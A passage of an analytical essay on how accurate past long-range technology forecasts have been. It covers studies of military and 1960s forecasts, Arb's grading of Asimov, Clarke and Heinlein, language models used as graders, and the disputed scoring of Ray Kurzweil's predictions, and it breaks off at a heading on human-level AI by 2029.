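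Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, used the same 30 percent rule in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), a later study for Open Philanthropy. She took 769 forecasts about technology, population, the economy, energy and other subjects from sixteen documents, most of them published in the 1960s and 1970s or around 1980. Her team could establish what had happened for 435 of the forecasts, and she dropped 12 with extreme timing errors from the statistics.

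In one of the twelve, a RAND panel predicted in 1964 that by 1984 the military would have a lightweight rocket weapon for individual soldiers. Applying the rule, the researchers matched this forecast to the bazooka of 1942 and counted it as a failure because it was off by 42 years, although they suspected they had misunderstood it.

Mullins's figures give a rough idea of how much the timing requirement matters. Of the 423 remaining forecasts, 152 (36 percent) came true near the predicted year, but her table of timing errors covers 236 (56 percent) whose events happened at some point. More than a third of the events that happened therefore counted as failures because of their date. Even 56 percent, which includes events that came after the target year, is well below Kott and Perconti's 76 percent. The rest of the difference must come from other things, such as partial credit, the lenient standard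 of requiring only a tested prototype, and the choice of forecasts.

Fye and colleagues found that forecasts succeeded less often as the horizon lengthened. The 30 percent rule cannot explain this, because the margin it allows grows in proportion to the horizon. Mullins found no such fall, but the two samples differ in several ways. Fye and colleagues discarded forecasts more than twenty years ahead as outliers, whereas these make up most of Mullins's sample. Open Philanthropy also chose her documents partly for their analytical rigour.

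Mullins concludes that no horizon was more accurate than another. Her own comparison with random guessing suggests otherwise. She assumed that an event was equally likely to happen in any of 59 years, a span made up of the longest horizon (36 years) and the largest remaining timing error (23 years). For a horizon of t years, the allowed range is 0.3t years on each side plus the target year itself, so a random guess succeeds with probability

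(0.6t + 1) / 59

This averages 21 percent over all horizons from 1 to 36 years, and she used that figure for every comparison. The table shows her success rates next to the probabilities for each horizon.

| Horizon | Forecasts | Success rate | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 47 | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 124 | 34% | 13–22% |
| More than 20 years | 252 | 37% | 23–38% |

Ten-year forecasts did almost three times as well as guesses. Forecasts more than twenty years ahead did little or no better than guesses, because the wide margin of error made guessing easier: a 33-year forecast could be nearly ten years early or late and still count as a success. The model of guessing is crude, since it assumes that every event happens eventually, but the comparison still shows that a success rate can stay steady while skill falls.

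Mullins also compared methods, including trend extrapolation. Forecasts from quantitative trend analysis did best, succeeding 49 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for those from models and 17 percent for those from expert opinion. However, nearly all the expert forecasts came from the one RAND report, and the trend forecasts came from three documents with very different results. NASA's *Outlook for Space* had a success rate of 68 percent, while only 2 of 10 forecasts in a United Nations report on agriculture succeeded. With so few documents, it is hard to separate the effect of the method from the effects of the people who used it and the subjects they chose.

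Fye and colleagues had concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. The claim about experts is not supported by Mullins's sample, where 19 of 58 expert forecasts had come true at any date, compared with 52 of 78 from trend analysis.

Technology forecasts of all kinds succeeded 37 percent of the time, about twice the rate for economic forecasts. Mullins also graded 32 forecasts from *The Year 2000* and counted 12 successes. Some of those forecasts concerned population and the labour force, so she was not regrading the hundred innovations.

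### Technologies that nobody forecast

All these studies grade only forecasts that people made, so they don't show how many important technologies nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti call this "perhaps a far more profound limitation" than the difficulty of interpreting vague statements, and point out that a country can suffer as badly from failing to foresee a weapon as from expecting one that never arrives.

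Omissions don't lower a forecaster's hit rate. Someone who predicted in 1967 only that businesses would use computers everywhere would have scored 100 percent and missed most of what followed. Suppose a list of 100 predicted innovations contains 45 hits, and 150 innovations of similar importance, including those 45, arrived over the same period. The hit rate is 45 percent, but the list predicted only 30 percent of the innovations that arrived. Nobody has calculated this second figure for Kahn and Wiener or for the military forecasts. Doing so would require a list of important technologies drawn up by people who hadn't seen the forecasts.

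The National Academy of Engineering's *The Past Half Century of Engineering* (2015) has an informal version of the exercise, which considers which items in a ranking of great engineering achievements people could have foreseen. They could have expected a highway system to follow the car and household appliances to follow electrification, and the mechanisation of farming was likely given the other advances of the time. These links are easy to see afterwards, so showing that forecasters could have made them would require finding predictions published before the event.

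The omissions matter for the look-back argument because a count of failed predictions that leaves them out does not show whether forecasters expected too much change or too little. More than half of Kahn and Wiener's innovations failed to arrive on time, which suggests that they expected too much, but technologies they did not foresee also changed how people live. For the same reason, the list alone does not establish Kay's claim that a projection would have overshot nearly everywhere, though he can support it with productivity statistics.

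### Where AI and robots belong

If forecasts about information technology come true about 80 percent of the time and others about half the time or less, it matters which group AI is in. AI runs on computers and has benefited from cheaper and faster chips, so it seems to meet Albright's condition of sustained trends in capability and cost. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than others, though their data did not show why.

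However, most of the successful forecasts were about technologies other than AI. The best-graded items from 1967 concerned communication links, broadcasting and the spread of computers into business. In the military set, the information group is largely about sensors, networks and displays. Only a few statements required a machine to interpret what it sensed, such as recognising a target without human help, and Kott and Perconti do not report a separate score for them. Their 0.87 is therefore a base rate for a set of forecasts in which only a small minority concern AI. It supports the view that computing will keep getting cheaper more directly than it supports any claim about what AI systems will be able to do.

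Robots fit neither group well. Kott and Perconti put unmanned ground vehicles under platforms, in the physical group, which scored 0.66, but the assessors rated the forecasts about these vehicles highly. Of the eight who rated the forecast of an unmanned tank, gun or mortar, six gave it full marks, one gave it 0.7 and one gave it zero. The forecast of a robotic scout vehicle scored about as well. By contrast, six of the seven who rated the forecast of a tilt-rotor combat aircraft gave it only 0.5.

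These forecasts could come true with very little AI, because a soldier can steer an unmanned vehicle by remote control. A robot that works in a house or a factory without an operator needs perception and planning, which improve with computing, as well as hands, motors and batteries, which may improve much more slowly. Albright's test is more useful here if a forecaster applies it to each part, because a long trend in software is little evidence that batteries will improve as quickly.

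Wise found that predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Kahn and Wiener expected automated grocery and department stores by 2000. In the late 1990s, Kay judged that such stores were technically feasible but that people didn't want them.

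## Three science-fiction writers graded, and the dispute over the result

Kahn and Wiener were professional forecasters, and the US Army helped pay for some of the technologies in the military forecasts. Holden Karnofsky asked how well people had done without either advantage in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. He cites the economist Tyler Cowen for the common objection that people should first check how well past thinkers predicted the future, without choosing them because they became famous for being right.

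Karnofsky chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. He remembered the phrase "Big Three", looked it up and took the names he found. All three thought a great deal about future technology, but they were famous for their stories. In 2022 Karnofsky commissioned the research consultancy Arb to grade the forecasts in their non-fiction.

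This way of choosing may not remove the bias entirely. One reader of the results suggested that writers were less likely to become classics if their imagined futures soon looked ridiculous.

### From 475 files to a hit rate

Arb collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction. Its researchers searched the text for phrasings typical of predictions, read through it by hand and worked with contractors to score the hundreds of predictions they found. They dropped any unrelated to technology. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally set the deadline itself, using the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions.

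A prediction got 2 points if it was unambiguously right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was unambiguously wrong. The graders also rated its difficulty by guessing how far it departed from what people expected at the time:

1. common knowledge
2. what most experts already believed
3. a guess that continued a visible trend
4. a guess that went beyond the trend or gave unusual detail
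5. real foresight, where there was no trend to follow

Arb's spreadsheet combines these ratings into a single score:

score = relevance × log₁₀(years ahead) × (difficulty / 5) × (correctness / 2)

Relevance is 1 for claims purely about technology, 0.66 for claims about technology and the economy, and 0.33 for claims about technology and culture. In 1986, for example, Clarke predicted that doctors in 2019 would turn to computers for a second opinion. Arb rated this correct with a difficulty of 3, so it scores 1 × 1.52 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.91.

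Karnofsky used plain hit rates instead. He counted only forecasts that looked at least thirty years ahead, and he left out ambiguous cases and near misses. The table shows his counts, plus a row for difficulty 1 to 3 calculated by subtraction.

| Forecasts 30 or more years ahead | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23 of 52 (44%) | 129 of 277 (47%) | 19 of 60 (32%) |
| Technology only | 11 of 15 (73%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 34 (41%) |
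| Difficulty 1 to 3 | 13 of 31 (42%) | 115 of 253 (45%) | 18 of 43 (42%) |
| Difficulty 4 or 5 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |
| Difficulty 4 or 5, technology only, definite date | 5 of 6 | 6 of 11 | 0 of 1 |
| Ambiguous or near miss, left out above | 14 | 48 | 7 |

The three writers had similar hit rates, 42 to 45 percent, when they stayed close to common opinion or a visible trend. Heinlein's poor overall result comes from his seventeen forecasts that went beyond the trend, of which one was right.

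Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on difficult forecasts than on easy ones, which is odd if the ratings measure difficulty. This could be chance, because the samples are small. But a forecast can also match expert consensus and be wrong because the experts are wrong. For example, Arb gave a difficulty of only 2 to Clarke's suggestion that aircraft would one day carry even the bulkiest freight.

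Asimov made his best-known forecasts in 1964, about the year 2014. He wrote that people would study documents and read passages from books on a phone's screen, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, with a manned expedition being planned. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the surface. In 1949, Clarke expected robot explorers to be all over Mars by about 1983. Heinlein predicted in one text that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that medicine would have conquered it, along with cancer and tooth decay.

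Arb's "strict" accuracy figures for technology forecasts differ from Karnofsky's mainly because Arb counts ambiguous forecasts as resolved but not as correct. Applying this rule to Karnofsky's counts lowers Asimov's accuracy from 73 to 48 percent, because 8 of his 23 technology forecasts were ambiguous. Clarke's falls from 51 to 43 percent and Heinlein's from 41 to 35. Arb's data also include some forecasts that looked less than thirty years ahead, such as one made in 1986 about 1993. The counts have also shifted slightly over time, because Arb paid readers five dollars for each cell in the data that was changed at their suggestion.

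Clarke's 277 forecasts amount to fewer than 277 independent pieces of evidence, because many come from one 1986 book about life in 2019. Arb took at least five forecasts from a single sentence in that book about future jobs for robots. It marked four right (undersea explorers, construction workers, crime fighters and nuclear plant inspectors) and one wrong (companions). Its evidence for crime fighters was robot police dogs and a bomb robot that Dallas police used to kill a suspect in 2016. A stricter grader could have asked whether the robots were fighting crime themselves or officers were operating them by remote control.

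In the same book, Clarke expected AI in 2019 to be "flirting with the beginnings of human-level abilities", a forecast Arb judged "Not right but not totally wrong". Karnofsky left out ambiguous cases, so the forecast most relevant to his question doesn't affect the percentages he reports. Arb marked as wrong the book's forecast that computers able to program computers would force thousands of programmers to retrain.

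### Whether half right is good enough

Karnofsky calls the three writers collectively mediocre but not hopeless. He finds Asimov impressive, Clarke solid and Heinlein unserious. Across this and other studies, he sees people getting 40 to 50 percent of their interesting predictions right, often while sounding far too confident. He treats overconfidence as a separate fault and doesn't take it to mean they had no foresight.

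From this he argues that forecasts of transformative AI, which would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, deserve to be taken seriously. The three writers put very little effort into their predictions, gave no probabilities and offered hardly any reasoning. Forecasters of transformative AI have surveyed hundreds of AI researchers, spent thousands of hours on reports and trained themselves to state probabilities well. If casual guesses come true almost half the time, he expects these forecasts to do better. Even if they do no better, he thinks the chance of transformative AI is high enough to justify far more attention to AI.

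Earlier results offer little evidence that more effort makes forecasts more accurate. The professionals who wrote *The Year 2000* got about 45 percent of their hundred innovations right, roughly the same as Asimov and Clarke, although the two sets of predictions may differ in difficulty. One reader expected the recent AI reports to do somewhat worse than the three writers, reasoning that analysts in institutions write to look respectable as well as to be accurate.

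Karnofsky goes further and says that the AI forecasts would deserve attention even if they were "Heinlein-ish predictions that are basically crap". Heinlein's success rate on difficult forecasts was 6 percent. A 6 percent chance of an enormous change may well deserve attention, but that argument depends on the size of the change, and it would apply to any large claim with a small chance of being true.

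The three writers' forecasts also may not be the right reference class. Another reader pointed out that a phone with a screen for documents is a modest change compared with machines that do scientific research better and faster than people. Clarke and Asimov were right about half the time on difficult forecasts, but that doesn't mean every difficult forecast has a 50 percent chance of coming true.

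Karnofsky puts much weight on how nonobvious Asimov's forecasts were. Gizmodo's *Asimov's 2014 Predictions Were Shockingly Conservative* disputes this, arguing that popular futurism had already promised everything in the 1964 article and that nearly all of it appears in *The Jetsons*, a television cartoon of 1962–63. But popular futurism also promised much that never happened, so picking out the right parts would have shown some skill. Whether Asimov showed that skill depends on how many of the wrong parts he also picked.

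Scientific American concludes instead from Asimov's misses that new technologies almost always arrive later than science-fiction writers imagine. It blames some delays on a lack of will. Companies began to build large desert solar stations, for example, once economic and political obstacles fell. Asimov predicted what engineers could do more accurately than he predicted the timing.

### One big idea or deep knowledge

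The programmer Dan Luu judged futurists much more harshly in his own review. To avoid picking people for their results, he started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions as written. No one whose predictions were concrete enough to grade scored above about 10 percent. The business writer Patrick Dixon got 10 percent, Kurzweil 7 and the physicist Michio Kaku 3, though Luu read only about half of Kaku's book.

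Luu attributes the poor results to applying one or two big ideas, usually exponential progress, to every subject with little knowledge of it. His clearest example of a look-back argument that failed is Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970). Toffler pointed to rising population, economic output and travel speeds, and strongly implied that all of them would keep growing exponentially. Luu thinks Toffler repeatedly declared a trend important and likely to continue just as it was about to stop.

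Dixon made a different mistake. His extrapolation was sound, but he drew the wrong conclusion from it about how people would live. In 1998 he saw that phone lines were getting cheaper and predicted that homes would have many of them by 2005. The price fell roughly as he expected, but households had no use for the extra lines.

For comparison, Luu looked at people he remembered as good predictors. The software engineer Steve Yegge got about 4.5 out of 9 for predictions he made in 2004. The economist Bryan Caplan won all 23 of the bets he had reported, mostly by taking the safe side against people with extreme views. Internal memos by Microsoft executives in the 1990s described in detail how important the internet would become, though the executives gave no dates that Luu could score. Luu thinks that Yegge and the executives did well because they knew their field thoroughly and had access to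 a lot of information about it. He adds that good predictors tend to study their own mistakes.

That explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it. Luu chose the successful forecasters from memory because they had been right, a bias he acknowledges. Yegge mostly predicted five to ten years ahead in his own industry, and Caplan could decline any bet he didn't like. Shorter horizons and easier questions might explain much of the difference.

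In an appendix, Luu accuses Karnofsky of rounding up. Luu would count near misses as misses and drop only ambiguous cases. Arb's data put both in one category, so the exact scores under his rule are unknown, but the table sets limits on them. If every omitted case were a miss, Asimov's score would fall from 44 to 35 percent, Clarke's from 47 to 40 and Heinlein's from 32 to 28. Luu agrees that all three writers would still score well above the futurists he graded.

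Luu's complaint about what counts as a prediction could matter more. Arb marked two passages as unambiguously right that Luu would not have graded at all. One consists of questions about what computers might do to professional sport, and the other is a claim that something "may well" happen. Luu argues that people who compare vague forecasts with precise claims about AI will expect too much of the precise claims.

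Luu also doubts that the recent AI forecasts are as rigorous as Karnofsky believes. One of the main reports estimates the chance of transformative AI by 2100, and by Luu's account that estimate ranges from 34 to 88 percent depending on how much cheaper computing becomes after 2025. Luu says its authors had no deep expertise in computer hardware and little basis for predicting how far the price would fall. If he is right, the model's complexity gives readers little reason to trust its final number. But critics can at least see which assumption to challenge, as they could not with an unexplained guess of 80 percent.

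Readers thought some of Arb's scores were too harsh and others too generous. In 1949 Heinlein predicted that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Arb took him to mean mass travel and marked him wrong. A reader objected that Sputnik flew eight years later, but one of Arb's data collectors replied that the passage was about a frail aunt who retires to the Moon. Heinlein also predicted that a continent-wide electronic brain would control all aircraft. Arb marked this right, apparently because of autopilots and a military command aircraft. The reader thought it was a complete miss and objected, and Arb agreed to change the score to ambiguous.

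Changing one score moves Heinlein's overall rate by less than two percentage points, but it matters a lot in the strictest categories. In 1964, Clarke forecast that people would be able to do business from Tahiti or Bali as well as from London. Karnofsky had counted this among Clarke's strictest successes. Arb then lowered its difficulty from 4 to 3, against Karnofsky's view, which removed it from a group that now has only eleven resolved forecasts.

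### What a record needs before anyone can learn from it

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, had already concluded that we can learn little from past forecasts about how accurate long-range forecasts can be, partly because of how the past ones were worded. A 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to check. It is harder to check a 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a program that could only pass IQ tests would count, or one that beat people at chess. If chess is enough, Deep Blue made the forecast true in 1997, but on a broader reading it was false in 2000.

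Even with clear wording, nobody can check calibration if the forecasters never stated how confident they were. Karnofsky chose not to ask Arb to estimate the writers' confidence because he wanted to know whether they had ever been right about anything nonobvious. But forecasts of transformative AI are usually probabilities, and the three writers' record can't show whether such probabilities are well calibrated.

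The records also lack a baseline. Muehlhauser would like to compare forecasts with a simple method applied to the same questions at the same time, such as a poll of educated people or a straight-line extension of the data. He finds the random-guess models of Fye and Mullins unconvincing as substitutes. This is the most serious gap for the look-back argument, because nobody knows how a plain extrapolation made in 1964 would have done on Asimov's list, so we can't tell from his record whether he did better.

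Muehlhauser also notes that forecasters seldom had much reason to be accurate. As far as he could tell, the people behind even the most prominent long-range studies never went back to check their results.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, had collected forecasts that avoid several of these problems. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues graded probabilities that people gave in 1988 and 1997 for events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The forecasters estimated how likely countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, how likely borders were to change. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasters what they call a sporting chance.

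They scored each answer with the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Always answering 50 percent gives a score of 0.25.

| Subject | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
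| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Expertise improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but made no significant difference to forecasts about borders. Nuclear experts also beat two simple baselines over 10 and 25 years. One was to predict no change, and the other was to give every country the actual base rate for the period, which nobody could have known in advance.

Error grew with the horizon for both nuclear and border questions, about 2.5 times as fast for borders. Some growth is unavoidable, because more can happen in a longer period. Of the 42 nuclear questions, 1 had come true after 5 years, 4 after 10 and 5 after 25. A forecaster who gave every country the true base rate would therefore get Brier scores of about 0.02, 0.09 and 0.10, despite using the same method at each horizon. So a rising Brier score alone doesn't show that forecasters lose skill as they look further ahead.

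In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators, Tetlock and colleagues say their results undercut the common generalisations that specialists can hardly beat well-informed generalists and that forecasts become less accurate further into the future. The results on borders, however, fit both generalisations rather well.

The nuclear result is also fragile. All five positive answers concerned India, Pakistan and North Korea, the only countries to declare themselves nuclear powers, and India and Pakistan held their tests in the same year. Only 4 of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counted as nuclear experts. Forecasters answered in steps of 10 percentage points, so they had to round small risks to 0 or 10 percent, and 65 percent of all answers were zero.

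Tetlock and colleagues also explain how a probability should grow with the horizon. If an event has the same chance f of happening each year, and the years are independent, its chance of happening within T years is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

A 1 percent yearly risk becomes 22 percent over 25 years and 63 percent over a century. Many people underestimate how quickly such risks add up. But the formula holds f, the yearly risk, constant, which is a poor assumption for an AI capability that gets closer every year. The study shows that some people can forecast slow changes 25 years ahead, but AI has not changed slowly.

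### Language models as graders

Arb's study took about eight person-weeks, which is one reason so few such records exist. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer tested whether language models could extract and score the predictions. He gave two OpenAI models an Asimov article from the *Toronto Star*. GPT-4o found anywhere from 6 to 17 predictions in it, even with settings meant to make every run the same. The reasoning model o1 varied less, finding 12 to 17.

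In a run that Spicer considered representative, the model matched 10 of Arb's 14 predictions and gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb. It missed two predictions about fertility and two about space. With only 10 matches, the true rate of agreement could be from about 35 to 93 percent. Spicer had also adjusted his instructions to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's, so the agreement is not independent evidence that either set of scores is right.

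Karpathy (2025), in *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, worked on a larger scale. He took the discussions of the 30 front-page articles for each day of December 2015 from Hacker News, a site popular with programmers. He then had GPT-5.1 Thinking look up what had happened since and grade the commenters from A+ to F. Grading the 930 discussions, including one on the announcement of OpenAI's founding, cost about $58 and took roughly an hour.

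This approach avoids much of the selection problem Cowen raised, because the commenters were ordinary users, not people chosen for being right. But few made dated forecasts, and Karpathy reports no comparison with human graders. A comment can also earn a good grade for sounding wise in hindsight even if it predicted nothing.

Forecasters can write predictions that are easier to grade. *Hurtling through 2026* set ten tasks for AI systems to complete within the year, gave each a probability of about 80 or 20 percent, and left much of the scoring in August to AI models. Ten forecasts are too few to measure anyone's calibration, but grading thousands would cost little at Karpathy's price of six cents a discussion.

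## Ray Kurzweil's forecasts from accelerating change

Luu gave the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts a hit rate of 7 percent, while Kurzweil puts it at 86 percent. Kurzweil, who built a reading machine for the blind and commercial speech recognition systems, has published dated forecasts since 1990. Many people believe that technical change is accelerating, but Kurzweil also states a rule for the acceleration and calculates dates from it, which makes his record the clearest test of this version of the look-back argument.

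### From a feedback loop to a date

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, starts from the fact that people use one generation of tools to make the next, so better tools help them make still better ones faster. His example in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) is that engineers designed the first computers on paper but now design them on computers, which work out many of the details. People also spend more on improving computing as it becomes better value, and Kurzweil argues that this makes the growth rate itself rise.

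Kurzweil accepts that any single method follows an S-curve. As a method nears its limit, engineers look harder for a replacement, which then begins a new S-curve. He thinks these successive S-curves add up to exponential growth that continues long after each method has reached its limit.

As evidence of accelerating change, Kurzweil plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, at constant prices, for 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Moore's law covers only the last of these technologies, integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

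The essay turns the feedback into a small model. Let V be the computing speed a dollar buys, W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers, and N the amount people spend on computing. With constants a and b:

V = aW

dW/dt = bNV

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = abNW, so knowledge grows at the rate abN. If spending stays constant, this is ordinary exponential growth. If spending grows exponentially, the growth rate does too, and the result is what Kurzweil calls double exponential growth. His own algebra slips here and ends in a formula whose growth rate rises only in a straight line, but the equations do support his conclusion. So does the curve he fitted to the machines:

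calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Kurzweil estimates that a human brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He assumes 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and 200 calculations per second for each connection. The curve reaches that level in late 2023. It stays finite at every date, unlike von Foerster's population formula. Kurzweil uses "Singularity" to mean a time when change becomes too fast for unaided humans to follow.

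The 2023 date depends much more on the growth rate than on his estimate for the brain. He calculates that if the brain were a thousand times more complex, computers would match it only about nine years later. Reaching his original estimate from the curve's value for 2000 takes about 23 doublings. That would happen in 2023 at one doubling a year, in 2034 at one every 18 months, and in 2046 at one every two years.

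There were reasons to doubt that growth would keep speeding up. In Kurzweil's model, extra spending makes progress faster, and a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of useful knowledge. Bloom and colleagues found that, for chips, each doubling took more researchers than the last. Their result is about researchers rather than computing power, but it casts doubt on Kurzweil's assumption that the gain in knowledge stays constant. Luu adds that chip companies were briefly beating their industry's targets around 2000. Engineers already expected both this and the growth in clock speeds to end.

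Kurzweil also applies the law to technical progress as a whole, whose rate he says doubles every ten years. Nobody has a unit for measuring this, and his estimate is too high even if the rate does double every decade. He says a century of progress at the 2001 rate would take only 25 years. That is true only if the rate jumps at the start of each decade to the level it should reach at the end. If the rate doubles smoothly, 25 years produce about 67 years' worth of progress, and a century's worth takes about 30 years.

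### Why his hit rate ranges from 7 to 94 percent

Most people who have graded Kurzweil's forecasts have used his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, in early 2010 Kurzweil counted 108 forecasts for 2009 and judged 102 of them correct or nearly so. By October he had a longer list of 147, and in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) he marks 115 of them entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86 percent of the list.

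Stuart Armstrong, who studied AI predictions at Oxford, was dissatisfied with the ratings of Kurzweil's forecasts he found online. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he described grading ten randomly chosen forecasts and finding five true to some extent, four false and one impossible to classify. He then asked volunteers to mark 172 statements about 2009 as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Nine people took part, and only one graded the whole list. A second group, on Youtopia, a website where volunteers earned points, graded more harshly.

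In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. In his instructions, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, he asked graders to ignore the pandemic and how specific or trivial a forecast was, so a prediction that people would breathe oxygen would count as true. He put the statements in random order and got 3,078 ratings from 34 volunteers, 24 of whom graded all 105. Karnofsky reports that 52 percent were flatly "false", and that false or weakly false outnumbered true or weakly true by almost three to one.

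Luu graded a different set of forecasts, Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions, which covers dates from 1985 to 2019. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited that list in an article repeating the 86 percent claim. Luu counted 4 hits among the 59 forecasts he could judge.

| Grader | Forecasts | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% | 3% |
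| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | Same list | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | about 24% | about 67% |
| Luu | 59 for 1985–2019 | 7% | 93% |

The volunteers' figures include "weakly true" and "weakly false" ratings, and the remainder are undecided.

Kurzweil and Armstrong divided the same forecasts for 2009 into 108, 147 and 172 pieces, and how the forecasts are divided affects the score. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first claim false and the second true. Counted separately, the two claims give a hit rate of 50 percent, even though the only interesting one failed.

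Luu errs in the other direction, since he usually marks a forecast wrong if any part of it is wrong. If a forecast has three independent parts, each with a 60 percent chance of coming true, all three come true 22 percent of the time. Another reader who required every part to be right judged 10 to 20 percent of Kurzweil's forecasts correct, while Armstrong had found about half correct.

Whether many of Kurzweil's forecasts count as correct also depends on how a word is defined. He predicted that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" by 2009. He marks this correct and cites music players clipped to blouses and a jacket with hidden pockets for gadgets. He also forecast that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. To get close to a dozen, he counts the printer on the desk and suggests that each core of a processor is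 a computer. He defended his claim that three-dimensional chips were common in 2009, but IEEE Spectrum found that they were still a niche product.

Forecasts that come true late are harder to judge. Kurzweil expected a top supercomputer to perform 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009. In late 2010 the fastest machine was nearly eight times slower, though IBM was building one that fast for 2012. A critic called the forecast "wildly, laughably wrong", while Kurzweil considered it a few years off. Both were describing the same error, because if speed doubles every year, a machine that is eight times too slow is three years behind. How much the error matters depends on how someone uses the forecast. A company that launched a product in the 2000s because it expected good speech translation could have gone bankrupt waiting, while a government planning for the 2030s could tolerate the delay.

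One problem with the 2019 percentages is that they are shares of individual ratings, not of forecasts. Luu averaged the ratings for each of the 105 forecasts and found that only 3 rounded to "true", which he takes as a better estimate of Kurzweil's accuracy. But by the same method only 32 round to "false", or 30 percent instead of 52. Averaging pulls scores toward the middle when graders disagree, so fewer forecasts count as either true or false.

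These gradings don't measure how much skill the forecasts took. Graders rated as most accurate for 2019 the statement that the human underclass would still be an issue. Next came the statement that privacy would be an issue despite strong encryption, a forecast Armstrong thinks was far from obvious in 1999. The few forecasts Luu marked correct included continued economic growth and the use of cochlear implants, both of which could be predicted without a law of acceleration. The five statements that every grader marked false were all about virtual reality, which Kurzweil expected to feel real to the touch and often be preferable to meeting in person.

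### The life-expectancy forecast

At the end of the 2001 essay, Kurzweil writes that life expectancy grew by a few days a year in the eighteenth century and a couple of weeks a year in the nineteenth. By 2001, he says, it was growing by "almost a half a year every year", and within ten years it would grow by more than a year every year. People's remaining life expectancy would then increase faster than they used it up, so he was in effect forecasting unlimited life expectancy by 2011.

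Luu compared the starting figure with measured rates. American life expectancy was rising by about 0.2 years per year, and by only 0.1 in the groups that already lived longest. The world average was rising by 0.3.

If the gain grows from half a year to a full year in ten years, it doubles at the same pace Kurzweil assumed for technical progress in general. The table keeps that doubling time and changes only the starting rate.

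| Yearly gain in 2001 | Series | Year when the gain reaches one year per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 years | Kurzweil's figure | 2011 |
| 0.3 years | World average | 2018 |
| 0.2 years | United States | 2024 |
| 0.1 years | Longest-lived American groups | 2034 |

Rounding up therefore moved the date forward by at least seven years. The world average comes closest to his figure but is the wrong series to extend. According to Luu, it was rising quickly mostly because countries with many early deaths were catching up with the rest, and that source of growth ends once they have caught up. Kurzweil later explained that he meant the years a person has left. The longest-lived groups are the best guide to that, and their life expectancy was rising most slowly.

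The assumed doubling was a bigger mistake. Kurzweil compared rates from three different centuries, and the last rate was inflated, so the gains appeared to accelerate. Luu points out that life expectancy since 1950, plotted year by year, follows roughly a straight line or flattens slightly. Gordon's American figures show the gains shrinking before 2001. Even if the gains had held at 0.2 years per year, they would never have reached one year per year.

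Kurzweil's later figures undercut the forecast. In his 2010 review, he writes that life expectancy rose from 37 to nearly 80 over the previous two hundred years. That is an average gain of about 0.2 years per year, less than half the rate in the 2001 essay. He also says past medical progress was linear because it depended on accidental discoveries, and he limits the law of accelerating returns to information technologies, though in 2001 he had applied it to all technology.

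The narrower law fits the record better, but Kurzweil adds that medicine has just become an information technology, because researchers can read the genome and test treatments on simulators. He reports that the cost of reading DNA had halved every year since 1990. Cheaper sequencing doesn't imply that patients will live longer at a similar pace. By 2016 he expected unlimited life expectancy by 2029, eighteen years later than the date he had forecast fifteen years before.

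### The computing forecasts and human-level AI by 2029

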